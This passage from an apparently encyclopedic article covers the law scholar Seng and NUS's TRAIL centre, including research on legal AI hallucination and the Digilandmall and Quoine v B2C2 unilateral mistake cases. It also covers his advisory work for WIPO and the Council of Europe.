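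The main technical remedy he discussed was retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a collection of documents, such as a database of judgments, and gives the model the relevant passages. This makes invented cases less likely and gives the user sources to check. The search may still return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one.

Seng's word "unavoidable" goes further than later research supports. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from regular patterns in the text, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model at this stage to get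 at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

Developers then tune the model towards tests that usually give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Kalai and his colleagues would deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is the required confidence. If t is 0.75, the model loses three points for an error, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

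They conclude that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Seng is therefore close to right about a general system that people expect to answer everything, but wrong about one that can decline. For a lawyer, a research tool that sometimes finds nothing is less convenient than one that always replies, but it is much safer.

Tests of legal products support his more modest point that retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to research tools and reported the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that used retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model. These figures include answers that cited a real source for a claim it did not support. Today's tools use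 much stronger models, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to how often a lawyer will now meet an error.

### From director to co-director, and the handover

Seng was still sole director at the end of September 2021, with David Tan as his deputy. NUS Law's *Understanding the Metaverse* listed Seng as co-director by 20 September 2022, the date of a conference on the metaverse. He therefore became co-director between those dates, and from then on he and Tan signed the centre's annual messages together.

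Seng was still co-director when the German delegation visited in February 2025. He stepped down later that year, and Tan Cheng Han and Ernest Lim, both academic fellows of the centre since its early days, joined David Tan as co-directors. Simester mentions the change after appointments made in July 2025 but does not give its month. Seng kept some connection with the centre, moderating Mason's seminar that September, while he took up his present post in the graduate programmes.

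Under the new directors, TRAIL has continued its seminars and careers talks and added a talk show, TechTalk@TRAIL. In the first episode, on 16 April 2026, Tan Cheng Han interviewed Min-Liang Tan, co-founder of the gaming company Razer, about AI, gaming and the law.

The centre's largest plan for 2026 is a two-day conference on AI governance and liability, which NUS Law announced in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Artificial Intelligence*. It is due to begin on 10 December. The co-organisers include Columbia, Oxford, Tsinghua and the universities of Toronto and Pennsylvania. The topics in NUS Law's call for papers include liability for AI agents and emotional manipulation by AI companions.

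## Advice to courts, governments and international bodies

Seng worked on legal responsibility for what software does long before he founded TRAIL. He assisted Singapore's Court of Appeal as amicus curiae (a non-party who helps the court on a point of law) in a dispute over printers that a website had offered at the wrong price. The court decided the case in January 2005. In 2020 the same court ruled on sales between two trading programs, and the Supreme Court, of which it is part, asked Seng for a commentary. Both cases concerned unilateral mistake, the contract doctrine that applies when one party is mistaken about a term and the other knows it.

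### The S$66 printers

On 8 January 2003 an employee of a company related to the online retailer Digilandmall accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer on three websites while working on a training template. The correct price was S$3,854 before tax on two of the sites and S$3,448 on the third, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). After the change, the sites showed a price of S$66 and the number "55" as the product description.

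Nobody at Digilandmall noticed the pricing mistake for five days. By the time a prospective customer asked about the price on the morning of 13 January, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. The company refused to deliver, and six of the buyers sued. *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a note in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, records that the six had ordered 1,606 printers between them. One man ordered 760 of them.

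The six included a lawyer and several accountants, and they had passed the news to one another early in the morning. Several had looked up the printer and found that it normally sold for about US$2,000. One ordered 100 after a friend told him the price was probably wrong, then emailed 54 friends and business associates to say he did not know whether the price was an error.

A buyer can normally hold a seller to the stated price, because courts look at what people communicated, not what they privately meant. The exception is a buyer who knows that the seller has made a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price. V K Rajah, the trial judge, found that the six knew of the mistake. He also widened the exception, holding that a contract is void if the buyer merely ought to have known of the mistake, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. He doubted that there was a separate remedy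 in equity, the more flexible rules that courts developed to soften the common law.

The buyers did not dispute Rajah's statement of the law, only how he had applied it to them. It was Seng who challenged it. He submitted that a contract is void at common law only if the other party actually knew of the mistake, and the Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion, though without crediting him. It also held that a remedy in equity does exist, and there it expressly accepted his submission that constructive knowledge alone is not enough to obtain it. The resulting rules are:

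| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party must know | Actual knowledge of the mistake, including wilful blindness | Constructive knowledge is enough |
| Further requirement | None | Impropriety, such as deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake |
| Effect on the contract | Void, as if it had never existed | Voidable, so a court may set it aside on terms |

The difference between void and voidable matters most to third parties. Suppose Digilandmall had delivered the printers, and one of the six buyers had resold one to a customer who knew nothing of the error. That customer would have acquired no rights under the original contract if it was void, but if it was only voidable, the court could consider the customer's position before deciding whether to undo the sale. Rajah's wider rule would have made more contracts void and left more of these customers unprotected.

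This is the clearest instance of a public body adopting Seng's advice. He is the only person the judgment credits with challenging Rajah's rule, so the court might not have examined the point so closely without him. But his submissions did not change who won, because the court upheld the finding that the buyers actually knew, with a slight reservation about one of them, and they would have lost under either version of the law.

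For the same reason, the court's remarks on equity did not strictly bind later judges. They have lasted anyway, and the court restated both sets of rules in 2020. By then the judges could see a difficulty in the equitable rules, which are meant for a person who does not know of a mistake but require that person to have behaved badly in relation to it. The court's 2005 example of someone who suspects a mistake and says nothing partly answers this, since a person can suspect a mistake without knowing of it. The 2020 majority did not resolve the difficulty.

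### How two programs agreed on a bad price

Fu observes in *algorithmic contracts* that the traditional rules of contract assume two people reaching an agreement. The printer buyers read a price and decided to order, but in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), nobody on either side saw the price until after the sales.

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore on which users traded cryptocurrencies. It also made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, placing the standing offers to buy and sell that let other users trade when they wished. To price these offers, a Quoine program collected prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked changes that this program needed. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new offers to exchange ether for bitcoin. Other users gradually used up the offers that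 remained.

By 19 April so few orders were left that the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed from Quoine. To close out the loans, it began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available, as it was designed to do.

The best price available soon came from B2C2, a trading company whose program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had foreseen that the list of orders might be empty, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He began with a very high figure, reduced it to 50 bitcoin, and settled on 10, against a market rate of about 0.04.

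When the orders ran out, B2C2's program offered ether at 10 bitcoin or slightly less, and the exchange accepted in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The exchange did not check whether its customers could pay, so it committed Pulsar to paying about 3,000 bitcoin when the firm had about 13.5.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made filled orders irreversible. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, found Quoine liable. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal, by four judges to one, upheld the finding of breach of contract. It reversed Thorley's finding that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust, and left open whether bitcoin is property.

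### Whose knowledge, and a mistake about what?

Quoine argued that the contracts were void or voidable because Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. To decide this, the court had to work out what a company "knows" when it acts through a program.

B2C2's program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a person acting under a mistake would accept an offer at the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit this. They would also have counted anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, so a trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running gets no protection. The court had an amicus in this case too, Goh Yihan of Singapore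 Management University, and its approach was consistent with his advice.

After the trial, the lawyers Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that it was unrealistic to treat a programmer as knowing about a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. Boonen had not foreseen even the type. Thorley found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, thought such a trade unlikely, and did not consider in detail how it might happen.

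That was enough to defeat Quoine, but the majority had already given another reason. A mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns a term. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Unless the age of the oats was part of the bargain, he had to take them, even if the farmer knew of his mistake. The majority applied the same rule to Pulsar and Tomita. Both programs had worked as designed and had produced the price between them. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances and not about a term.

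### Seng's commentary

Seng wrote his commentary in July 2020. According to TRAIL, he agreed with much of the decision on lesser points but thought the majority were wrong about the term. The mistake, he argued, concerned the price of the cryptocurrency, and in these circumstances the court should have treated the price as a material term. He pointed to the practice in stock markets of cancelling erroneous trades. He also argued that whether the program was deterministic was largely irrelevant to whether there had been a mistake, especially as the court had found no sharp practice and B2C2 was the first to question the trades. (B2C2's lawyers were Rajah & Tann, his own former firm.)

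He is persuasive on determinism. Pulsar would have been just as mistaken about the price if a clerk had followed the same instructions by hand, and a program can carry out its instructions perfectly in conditions where nobody would have given those instructions. But determinism does matter in deciding whose knowledge to examine. Boonen could tell in advance what his program would do with a given input, whereas the developer of a system that learns from data often cannot. Thorley expected the law to develop further once courts hear cases about such systems.

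The argument about price is harder to accept. Digilandmall's website showed S$66 when the company meant S$3,854, so the mistake was in the offer itself. The orders for Pulsar and Tomita had no set price. They were orders to trade at the best price on the exchange, and they were filled at that price. Seng could fairly reply that anyone who places such an order means a price near the market rate, and that 250 times that rate is outside any bargain the parties could have had in mind. Thorley accepted at trial that the mistake was about a term, but none of the five appeal judges did, not even Jonathan Mance, who dissented because he wanted to undo the trades.

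Seng's point would probably not have won Quoine the case. At common law the other party must actually know of the mistake, as Seng had argued in 2005. Thorley agreed with Seng about the term but still ruled against Quoine, because Boonen did not actually know of the mistake. TRAIL's summary does not cover how the commentary dealt with this requirement.

The stock market comparison suggests that experienced traders don't expect to keep the proceeds of an obvious error. But exchanges normally cancel such trades under published rules, so traders know beforehand what will happen. Quoine had tried to make such a rule. A month before the trades, it said in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The court held that it had not given users enough notice for this to become part of the contract.

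Mance reached the result that Seng's argument seems to point towards, but through equity. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have thought of the trades. Boonen had given the answer himself at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew when the contracts were made. If anything, they thought it showed his innocence, since a man who had planned to exploit such a fault would hardly have reported it. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall that B2C2 had at once recognised as resulting from an error.

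Equity is also the better remedy for a case like this. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance was unwilling to extend the common law partly because innocent buyers might acquire an interest before any human noticed the error. Seng's argument, if accepted, would have made the contracts void and such buyers' position less secure. The same concern led the court in 2005 to keep the common law rule narrow, as Seng had advised.

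The majority answered Mance that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results, so giving them one afterwards would rewrite the deal. This approach helps anyone who needs to know whether a trade is final. But the majority's test favours a programmer who never thinks about who might accept an extreme price. Constructive knowledge limits this, because a court can ask what a reasonable programmer would have realised, though Quoine still had to show that B2C2 had acted unconscionably. Mance has the stronger argument on these facts, because both sides could see the error within hours and B2C2 had not shown that a reversal would harm it.

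The commentary could not affect the ruling, which was already five months old, but it did reach judges. TRAIL reports that it appeared as an expert commentary in the first volume of a compendium of commercial cases from Singapore and China relevant to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade. The two countries' supreme courts published the book jointly, and their chief justices launched it by videoconference, according to the Supreme Court of Singapore. China Daily's *China, Singapore jointly publish international commercial cases related to BRI* (2020) reported that the launch took place at a judicial roundtable on 30 November 2020. Publication did not commit either court to Seng's view, but the Singapore court deserves credit for asking for a commentary on its own decision and then helping to publish one that disagreed with it.

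The Supreme Court had also invited him to speak about machine learning at the January 2020 conference of its international commercial court. He described programs that analyse past judgments or predict the outcome of cases, and explained why AI is difficult to apply to legal language.

### Law reform in Singapore

Seng began working on legislation around the time of the printer sales. From 2001 to 2003 he was director of research in the Technology Law Development Group of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body for the country's lawyers and judges. The Academy can study the law and recommend changes, but only Parliament can enact them.

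NUS Law also says that he sat on several government committees that "undertook legislative reforms" in information technology and intellectual property law. His membership shows that the government wanted his advice, but his profile names neither the committees nor the statutes. Members may also have opposed a committee's proposals, so membership alone is not a basis for crediting him with any particular provision.

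In late 2019, NUS was planning a new institute on internet studies, which became the NUS Centre for Trusted Internet and Community. Because of Seng's work on copyright notices, NUS asked him to contribute a part of the research programme on the takedown of falsehoods under Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019. The Act allows ministers to order the correction or removal of false statements online. TRAIL's account of 2020 mentions the invitation but doesn't report any findings. The work was university research rather than advice to the government, which already had the law in place.

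His copyright work would have been partly useful, because intermediaries have reasons to comply quickly with demands about other people's material under both copyright law and the falsehoods law. But an order under the falsehoods law comes from the state and disobeying it is an offence, whereas a copyright notice usually comes from a private owner and the intermediary may refuse it. A study of how often Google rejects bad requests therefore has no direct counterpart under the falsehoods law. A researcher would instead need to study how ministers choose their targets and how courts handle appeals.

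### WIPO and the Council of Europe

Abroad, Seng has been a consultant to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and related rights. According to NUS Law, his papers and monographs for the agency cover copyright exceptions for academic institutions, music copyright in the Asia-Pacific region, and the liability of internet intermediaries for what others post. An academic exception might let a lecturer copy a chapter for a class without asking the publisher. Seng also wrote his Stanford thesis on intermediary liability, which his WIPO work examines across many legal systems. WIPO's member states do not have to act on a consultant's study.

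Seng advised the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union, in 2020. Its European Committee on Crime Problems was considering a legal instrument on criminal liability for autonomous vehicles and asked scholars at TRAIL for their views. Seng replied that July with two colleagues from the law faculty, Helena Whalen-Bridge and Hu Ying.

Criminal law usually requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind in the same person. If a car is driving itself when it kills a pedestrian, the person in the driver's seat may have done nothing, and the software's engineers may never have imagined the situation. The court in *Quoine* faced a similar problem when it had to determine what a programmer knew, although he was not present when his program ran, but a criminal case may also lead to a prison sentence.

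TRAIL summarises four of the proposals. The three scholars wanted a broad definition of "autonomy", so that the instrument would cover the many separate tasks a vehicle's systems perform and not only fully self-driving cars. They would extend criminal liability to the interaction between vehicle and driver and to parts of the design and manufacturing process. They also suggested rules of evidence that would lighten or reverse the legal burden of proof, and stressed the importance of a mechanism for group liability as an alternative to criminal liability.

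Including the interaction between vehicle and driver is sensible, because a crash may happen just as the software hands back control, when neither the driver nor the system is fully in charge. The proposal to reverse the burden of proof has a practical justification, since the manufacturer holds the data and a prosecutor may be unable to show what went wrong inside the software. But it is also the proposal most open to objection, because it would require accused people to prove their innocence, and the presumption of innocence is part of the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council's own treaty. This objection is weaker if the accused is a large company facing a fine than if it is an engineer facing prison.

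Group liability avoids much of this difficulty. If the companies behind a vehicle were jointly responsible for the harm it caused, a victim would not have to identify the one whose component failed. Group liability would not satisfy those who think a reckless designer deserves punishment. TRAIL says that the Council asked for the scholars' views, but does not say whether the committee took up any of them.
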